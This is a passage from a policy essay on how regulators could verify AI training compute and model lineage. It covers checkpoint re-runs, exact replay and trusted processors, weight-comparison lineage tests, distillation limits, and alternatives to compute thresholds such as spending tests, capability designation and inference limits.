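The verifier should always re-run the first segment of a transcript, because random checks can easily miss a false starting point. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, 45 random checks have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, as with chip inspections. But a false starting point can involve only one false segment, the one that supposedly leads from random weights to the first checkpoint. If there are 1,000 segments, 45 random checks have only a 4.5 per cent chance of including it. The verifier should also look for suspicious jumps later on, and Shavit suggests that developers disclose the distance between neighbouring checkpoints to help the verifier decide where to look.

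The storage needed depends on how many checkpoints the developer keeps. If a run of 10²⁶ operations trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with the common Adam optimiser, each checkpoint holds three numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint takes up 4.9 terabytes.

| Segments | Storage for checkpoints | Compute for 45 checks | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
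| 1,000 | 4.9 petabytes | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 days |
| 10,000 | 49 petabytes | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 13 days |

Saving checkpoints also slows training. Shavit expects all of these burdens to grow in proportion to the developer's total compute, and thinks developers would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one. Developers would also have to keep transcripts of small runs, because a verifier who finds an unexplained piece of a model on a chip can't tell whether it came from a small run or a large one.

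To keep data and weights confidential, Shavit would have developers first send the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later they would load the real files into a trusted cluster with no outside connection. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports only whether the transcript passed. Each type of chip may need its own cluster.

A developer would find it harder to construct a false transcript if it committed to its settings and data by hashing them before training starts and having the chips log the hash. Nobody knows at that point what the weights will be when a chip later takes a snapshot, so the developer can't work backwards from the snapshot to invent a history. The commitment could also cover the starting weights.

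This method works for pre-training, where the data exist in advance. In RL, the data are generated during training, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to that case. A developer could perhaps commit to each batch of attempts just before training on it, but the verifier would then have to check many small commitments instead of one. RL has also grown faster than any other part of training since he wrote.

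### Hardware noise and forged proofs

Even an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round every result, so the order in which they add numbers matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so does adding another 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different types of GPU split large sums differently, and the discrepancies grow over many training steps. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but the same data and seed produced a different model on another type.

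A verifier therefore has to accept some difference between its own result and the developer's. The best-known method of this kind, proof-of-learning, dates from 2021. The verifier checks that the initial weights look random, re-runs selected segments of the training run, and accepts the transcript if each result is within a small distance of the recorded checkpoint. Proof-of-learning was designed for ownership disputes, in which the impostor has the final weights but not their training history.

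Several research groups have since shown that forged proofs can pass these checks. Srivastava and colleagues mention a later procedure that resists several known attacks, but it works only for supervised learning and assumes that models temporarily overfit the data they were just trained on.

Shavit's verifier faces a harder problem than an ownership dispute, because the developer knows the true history and might be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used on the original run. But the developer has to submit its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will use. That may deter a cautious company, though a regulator would struggle to defend a fine based on a secret test in court.

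### Exact replay

If two different GPUs could produce identical weights, the verifier would not have to tolerate any difference. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this for small models. The trainer calculates in a more precise number format than the finished model needs and rounds after each intermediate step, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. But when a value is close to a rounding boundary, one GPU may get 2.4999 and round down while another gets 2.5001 and rounds up. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and an auditor whose own result is also close to the boundary rounds the same way.

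The trainer and the challenger each hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes in a tree, with a single hash at the top that depends on all the others. If the top hashes match, all the checkpoints match. If they differ, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. The method is called "optimistic" because nobody repeats any training unless someone challenges the trainer.

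They tested it on three types of Nvidia GPU, training an image classifier with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The final weights were identical for every pairing of GPUs. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

These overheads look manageable, but the log of rounding decisions may be too large. For GPT-2 it took about 18 megabytes per training step of 512 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 550 petabytes, and a larger model has more intermediate results per token to log. The auditor needed fewer than one in ten million of the logged decisions. With coarser rounding it needed none in these two tasks, but training was slower. A way to predict which decisions matter would make the log much smaller,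 and Srivastava and colleagues name this as a goal for future work.

There are other obstacles to using the method on large models. Llama 3.1 405B is about 3,500 times larger than GPT-2. The method has not been adapted to training distributed over many machines, which is how every model near a legal threshold is trained. The auditor also repeats the entire run, which is reasonable in a dispute over a small model but not for 10²⁶ operations. The natural next step would be to combine exact replay with spot checks, so that the verifier re-runs only a few segments and requires an exact match.

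### Mathematical proofs and trusted processors

In principle, the developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to avoid showing its data to any auditor. This is a mathematical method of convincing a verifier that a calculation was correct without disclosing its inputs. It is still far too slow for training. According to Srivastava and colleagues, one such system needed 22 minutes for a single training step of an image model with about 10 million parameters, while their own method took six seconds for a comparable step.

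Another approach relies on a secure area inside an ordinary processor (CPU), where the machine's owner can't interfere with the program. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), untrusted GPUs do the heavy calculation while a program in the secure area repeats random parts of it as a check. This added 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the training time on language tasks, whereas running everything inside the secure area took eight to nine times as long. The method works with older GPUs that have no security features, which matters because most existing chips will stay in use for years.

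Their system verifies that a developer followed a privacy procedure that limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise. The overhead is measured against training with that procedure, which is already slower than ordinary training. But the design would suit lineage records well, because the secure area holds the model's weights from the first step to the last. It could presumably also hash the weights before and after training, count the steps and sign the result. That would supply most of the linked record without relying on the developer's word.

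Ge and colleagues also guard against a dishonest trainer exploiting the tolerance for noise a little at a time. Their program adds up the discrepancies it has accepted and stops accepting them when the total gets too high. A verifier could similarly carry forward unexplained compute from one quarter to the next. Rare manipulations can still escape the program's random checks, but in the experiments they brought the trainer little benefit, partly because the privacy procedure limits how much any one step can change the model. Ordinary training has no such built-in limit, so a system for lineage records would probably need more frequent checks.

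### Inferring descent from the models themselves

All of these methods rely on the developer's records. If these are missing or false, a regulator can still compare the finished model with a suspected parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test.

Their idea is that if a child model really came from a given parent, what the parent knew should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning changed. To capture the change, they build a third set of weights:

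third model = parent's initial weights + parent's weights − child's weights

They give all three models the same inputs and turn the responses into lists of numbers. For language models, they used 300 prompts with five responses each. A small network, trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known, combines the child's list with the third model's and measures how closely the result resembles the parent's, and a high score indicates that the child descends from the parent.

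| Models | True links detected | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B family | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B family | 99% | 1% |
| Phi-4, Qwen-3, Mistral and Gemma families | 98–99% | 1–3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (images) | 100% | 2% |
| Two types of small image classifier | 99–100% | 0–2% |

Shang and colleagues ran an older method on the Llama family, and it found 80 per cent of the true links but wrongly flagged 33 per cent of the unrelated pairs. The new figures are much better, though the samples of language models are small (the third row is based on 20 variants in four families).

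Even a low rate of false alarms makes the test unsuitable for searching through many possible parent models. At a rate of 2 per cent, a regulator who compared a new model with 1,000 possible parents would get about 20 false matches. The test is much more useful when someone already suspects a particular parent, as when users noticed the resemblance between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5.

It can also help reveal when a developer has named a model's grandparent as its parent to leave out the training run in between, because the grandparent would get a noticeably low score. For one type of image classifier, parents typically scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents 0.54 to 0.57 and great-grandparents 0.39 to 0.45, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. In the Llama family, a true parent scored higher than a false one in about 98 per cent of comparisons. But Shang and colleagues had too few long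 chains of language models, so they used sibling models in place of grandparents and grandchildren.

The fading of the signal is a problem for the lineages that matter most to a compute threshold. Cursor put three times the parent's total compute into Composer 2, and nobody has tested whether the signal survives that much further training. If it weakens with each ordinary round of fine-tuning, a very large round may weaken it too. Removing a large share of the weights also defeats the test in language and image-generating models, but it badly damages the models.

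The examiner needs the weights of both models, which Shang and colleagues imagine a trusted authority obtaining through the courts. The examiner also needs the parent's initial weights, which developers hardly ever publish. In the Llama experiments, the researchers got around this by treating Meta's released model as the starting point and testing links between its fine-tuned descendants. They did not test the link between Meta's model and its first generation of descendants, the link a regulator would most often want to establish. Shavit's rule would solve the problem of missing initial weights for new models, because anyone with the seed can regenerate them.

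### What the tests reveal about distillation

A student model trained from random weights has no inherited weights to find. It may also have a different architecture from its teacher, which makes the subtraction in the formula impossible. When the architectures differ, Shang and colleagues distill the student back into a model with the suspected ancestor's architecture and test that model.

Shang and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers. The original model classified 89.9 per cent of test images correctly. A student distilled from one of its descendants classified 65.4 per cent correctly, and the test detected the connection 76 per cent of the time. For a weaker student, with 48.6 per cent accuracy, detection fell to 36 per cent. They describe the 76 per cent result as "almost perfect", which overstates it, since the test missed about one case in four. They published no false-alarm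 rate for this experiment and did not repeat it with language models.

A positive result here would show that two models behave alike, which could be because one learned from the other or because both learned from the same third model or public text. Such a test could support an accusation like the one against Moonshot, but it could not establish how many of Claude's answers Moonshot used, or whether Moonshot trained on them at all. The examiner would also need Claude's weights.

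Transcripts are more informative about distillation when the student learns from its teacher's output probabilities. Re-running that training requires the probabilities, so an honest transcript has to include them or the teacher itself. When the student learns from generated text, the transcript contains only the text. A verifier can confirm that the student trained on it, but this doesn't reveal which model wrote it.

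### Documenting the rest

A regulator depends on documentation for links that leave no trace in the weights. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing each model's ancestry as a graph, with models, data sets and other inputs as points and 13 kinds of dependency as arrows. It lists adapting another model's weights separately from distillation and from using other models to generate, label and filter data. A regulator could therefore apply almost any attribution rule to the graph by choosing which arrows to follow.

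They drew maps for 15 families of models by hand from public documents and found 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. The map for the OLMo 3 family alone has 1,357. OLMo's developers are unusually open about how they make their models, so a large map may reflect good documentation more than complicated ancestry.

The maps have gaps that matter for counting compute. Hong and colleagues don't intend them to be exhaustive, and stop tracing when they reach a website, another company's interface or another foundation model. They suggest recording each model's owner and date, but not its training compute or a hash of its weights. Both would be easy to add because the format is flexible. One map can also build on another, so each developer would need to document only its own work and link to the maps of the parent models.

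A developer may not know all of its model's ancestors. Hong and colleagues found in Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4 that an early version had accidentally learned from made-up outputs of Claude 3 and repeated them. A company that can overlook text from its own earlier model can hardly be expected to list every other model whose outputs got into its data.

### Which links can be proved

The evidence for a link depends mainly on whether weights or data passed along it:

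| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Two records refer to the same weights | Matching hashes | Proof, with existing methods |
| The declared starting weights are fresh | Regenerating them from a short seed | Proof, if the rule fixes the generator |
| The run really led from the declared start to the declared result | Re-running segments; trusted processors | Exact for small models; open to forgery or untested for large ones |
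| A model without records descends from a known one | Comparison of both sets of weights | Strong inference after light fine-tuning, unknown after heavy training |
| A student learned from a particular teacher's text | The developer's documents; the teacher's usage logs | Mostly declaration |
| No other model contributed | None | Declaration only |

The first two rows need no new hardware, and a regulator could require both soon. At present, a developer can omit any mention of the parent model. Under these requirements, it could still lie about its starting weights, but it would have to file a specific false statement, which investigators could later compare with the weights, a transcript or an employee's account.

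The last row shows why these checks are limited for distillation. A verifier can confirm a parent model that the developer has named, and can sometimes find one the developer hasn't named. But no transcript or test can establish that a training set contains nothing written by another model, so a total that includes the compute used for teacher models or generated data will always depend partly on the developer's honesty.

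## Triggers that do not depend on a model's compute total

Some critics would rather drop compute thresholds than improve the way regulators count. They argue that no legal duty can work if it depends on one model's training compute, for three reasons:

1. Developers can divide a model's training among periods, chips and companies, so that no single record shows the total.
2. Nobody can fully know a model's lineage, so even an honest total may leave something out.
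3. A model's abilities depend less and less on how much compute went into training it.

### The critics' case

Hooker (2024) made early versions of all three points in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Developers often publish models between training stages so that others can continue the training, and she expected this to make operations increasingly hard to add up. She also thought it might be impossible to trace training that runs on many participants' hardware.

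Most of Hooker's evidence concerns the third point. Aya 23 8B has only 4.5 per cent as many parameters as BLOOM 176B, an older language model, but easily outperforms it. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years. These examples compare models by parameter count rather than training compute, so they are weaker evidence against thresholds than they appear. But she also cites estimates that techniques applied after training, such as letting a model reason at length, can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20.

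Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, that governments will find it harder to see the full scale of a training run if developers can split it across several data centres. He expected the methods to improve because nearly everyone in AI research has legitimate reasons to want them, including power shortages and the cost of chips.

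*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds two problems that no method of counting compute solves easily. First, if a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to serve its users might count as training. Second, a model above the threshold might discover a better architecture, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. The new model would owe much of its ability to the old one, but it would have no recorded parent or teacher because it took neither weights nor data from it.

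### How far the argument holds

Dividing a run hides the total from a verifier but not from the developer, who still has to report it. So the first point matters when a developer is willing to lie, or when the law doesn't say whose operations count. Ball wasn't very worried that leading AI companies would hide their runs, but asked what would happen if "some other actor" did. Dividing a run also has drawbacks. A developer that trains slowly falls behind competitors, and one that disperses a run needs more chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that developers of the most advanced models can't easily cut training compute without making the model less capable. The first point is therefore a much stronger argument against a treaty between rival states than against a domestic reporting law.

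Gaps in a lineage matter only if the missing compute could push the total over the threshold. A rule can require developers to report the names and hashes of parent models. But the critics are right that developers cannot get the full history of a teacher model they can use only through another company's interface.

The weakening link between compute and ability is the most serious of the three problems, because it would remain even if every developer reported honestly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

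Defenders of thresholds reply that training compute is only a first filter. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators would then examine more closely. Epoch AI sees a similar role for it. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, since regulators can clear those after a closer look, but it does not address o1-mini, which the filter would exclude from that examination.

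Regulators could lower the threshold to allow for improvements made after training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 30 times the training compute. To catch every model that might reach the abilities typical of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would have to be between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The American threshold would then be close to the European one, which Erben and colleagues already consider too low.

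Defenders of compute thresholds can also argue that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models with the most training compute, giving regulators some warning before small models catch up. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, observed that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 has since been at least one exception, if Epoch AI is right that it took less than GPT-4.5. The warning may also be short. According to Ball, models with 8 billion parameters took 18 months to match the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks, but o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months.

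### What else could trigger a duty

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, finds that existing rules for frontier AI largely agree on what developers must do but differ on what to regulate. The table shows which of the three problems each alternative would solve if it replaced the compute threshold, and how it would deal with two difficult cases:

| Trigger | Divided training | Unknown lineage | Ability without compute | Small firm modifying a strong open model | Model never released |
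|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Solved within one company | Solved within one company | Solved within one company | Missed | Missed if the company sells nothing |
| Company research spending | Solved within one company | Solved within one company | Solved within one company | Missed | Covered |
| Cluster registration | Partly solved | Not solved | Not solved | Missed | Hardware covered, model unknown |
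| Capability tests and designation | Solved | Solved | Solved, if the tests are good | Covered, if somebody notices | Missed, unless the developer reports it |
| Limits on inference | Solved for training, but users can divide their requests | Solved | Partly solved | Missed on the firm's own chips | Mostly missed |

### Company revenue and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers instead of individual models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. How the company divides its training among models, chips or quarters then doesn't affect whether it is covered. The rules can apply to its small models and to a teacher model it never releases. They can also address risks that don't come from any one model, such as a stolen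 algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

The $500 million revenue tests in state law only narrow the compute test. A company of any size is outside SB 53 if all its models stay below 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no products has only the lighter duties, even if it trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A test of research spending would cover this laboratory fully.

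Companies could try to get around a spending test by splitting up. California also counts affiliates' revenue, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, and *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates by common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to similar tests in banking and labour law, and think so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split up would be obvious.

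Calendar years create the same problem as reporting periods for chips. A developer that spends $800 million in the second half of one year and $800 million in the first half of the next has spent $1.6 billion in 12 months, but may stay below $1 billion in each calendar year. A rolling 12-month total would fix this.

The $1 billion limit is also quite high. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, as estimated earlier, a company that spends a fifth of its research budget on its final training run could pass the American compute threshold every year with a research budget of $500 million.

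Small firms are the main gap, and lowering the limit would help only a little. A firm that spends $10 million improving a strong open model is far below any limit meant for large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for those models.

The United States may try a company-level trigger. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. The government would still need a test to decide which companies must join.

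### Registered clusters

A regulator with a register of large clusters knows, before a large training run starts, who could carry it out. A cluster stays on the register even if a developer spreads the run over several quarters. But Rahman's simulation suggests that training at small, dispersed sites weakens any rule based on cluster size.

The register also gives no information about lineage or about small models with strong abilities. A modifier that adds 10²⁴ FLOP to an open model needs only about 1,000 H100s for a month at 40 per cent utilisation. These chips have a combined peak of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the threshold above which the revoked US order required companies to report a cluster.

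Identity checks on cloud customers have a similar weakness. SB 1047 would have required them only for customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Ball objected that a customer who spread a run over several facilities might not reach the threshold at any of them. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether a run could be split between data centres with different owners. Cursor's work with Fireworks AI on Composer 2 has since partly answered this, but only for reinforcement learning, which needs relatively little communication between sites.

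### Capability tests and official designation

A regulator that tests what a model can do doesn't need to know how it was trained. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if it finds "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those captured by the set threshold". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a student model distilled from a large teacher might therefore fall under the stricter rules even if its own training compute is low. The compute threshold still matters here, because the models above it are the standard for comparison.

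Testing is a less certain basis for a legal duty than counting operations. If a model gets 70 per cent of questions right on average, its score on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With a limit of 70 per cent, whether that model is covered depends on chance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists deeper problems. Test questions can leak into training data, small differences in wording can change results, and it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests that matter. Reliable results come only after training, so a developer can't know in advance which rules will apply.

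Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if those properties trigger duties. To prevent this, a regulator can require tests, but it then needs another trigger to decide who must run them.

If a small firm modifies a model and publishes the weights, anyone can test the modified model, though the regulator has to pick it out from tens of thousands of variants. A model that a company uses only internally may be far more capable, but the regulator can't test it without knowing that it exists.

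Designation also gives officials discretion. If they don't publish their criteria, developers can't plan for the decision and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration regularly stops frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria".

Hooker suggests a more predictable method. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. The threshold would then adjust as models improve. However, the number of models examined would depend on which ones the regulator counts. The top 5 per cent of 200 models would be ten, but it would grow to 50 if the regulator also counted 800 lightly modified copies, even though nothing had changed at the frontier. Examining a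 fixed number, such as the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem, but developers still wouldn't know before training whether their models would be examined.

### Limits on inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main compute thresholds do not count inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. It suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show why some people want to regulate inference compute as well.

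A limit on a model's total inference compute would mostly measure how popular the model is. Suppose a model uses 10¹¹ parameters per token and writes 10,000 tokens per answer, so each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A service that gives 100 million such answers a day uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day. One user who has the model attempt a hard problem 1,000 times uses 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of that.

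Limiting the number of attempts per user would address the risk more directly. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, while a limit of 100 attempts reduces it to under 10 per cent. But ten accounts with 100 attempts each bring the chance back to 63 per cent, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same user, much as a verifier has to link separate training runs. The provider would also have to monitor what people ask, which intrudes on privacy far more than counting training operations does.

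Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. He found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and his ratings don't cover open models on the user's own hardware. Inference limits therefore suit commercial services, where the provider can see the requests.

### Combining two triggers

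A law can cover developers that meet both a compute threshold and a second test, such as a minimum cost, or developers that meet either one. Requiring both narrows the law, and any model that falls below the compute threshold still escapes it. SB 1047's final version required both, adding a minimum compute cost of $100 million to its compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. At that rate, if $100 million buys 10²⁶ operations now, it would buy about 2.5 × 10²⁶ in three years, and the effective threshold would rise to that level. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to a twenty-seventh of today's amount over the same period. A cost condition therefore helps keep a law focused on the biggest spenders but makes it worse at covering a fixed level of danger.

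Requiring developers to notify the regulator when they meet either a compute test or a spending test closes more gaps than using one test alone. For example, a developer could have to notify the regulator if a model's training compute, including that of all its weight ancestors, passes 10²⁶ FLOP, or if the company and its affiliates spend more than $1 billion on AI research in any 12 months. A developer that passes the spending limit would have to list all the models it uses, including internal ones, and the regulator would have them tested. Full duties would apply to any model that passes 10²⁶ FLOP or performs as well in testing as the models that have.

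Suppose Company X spends $1.5 billion a year. It trains a teacher model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for internal use and sells a student model whose total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither model reaches the compute threshold, so X isn't a frontier developer under California's law, whatever its revenue. Under the combined rule, X has to list both models because of its spending. If the teacher does as well in the tests as models above 10²⁶ FLOP and the student doesn't, X has full duties for the teacher only.

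X then publishes the teacher's weights. Firm Y adds 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for about $25 million. Y is far too small for the spending test, but its model's total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds the compute threshold. Firm Z adds only 10²⁵ FLOP, so its model's total is 9 × 10²⁵ and neither test covers it. The regulator could still designate Z's model, but only after finding out about it.

The rule could cover Z by requiring a short notice from anyone who publishes or sells a modified version of a model subject to full duties. Z would need to know only its parent model's legal status, which the regulator could publish, and nobody would have to calculate a compute total. The rule could exempt hobbyists by requiring the notice only above a small amount of added compute. A firm that hid its parent model would still avoid the requirement, unless someone recognised the model from its behaviour, as users did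 with Composer 2.
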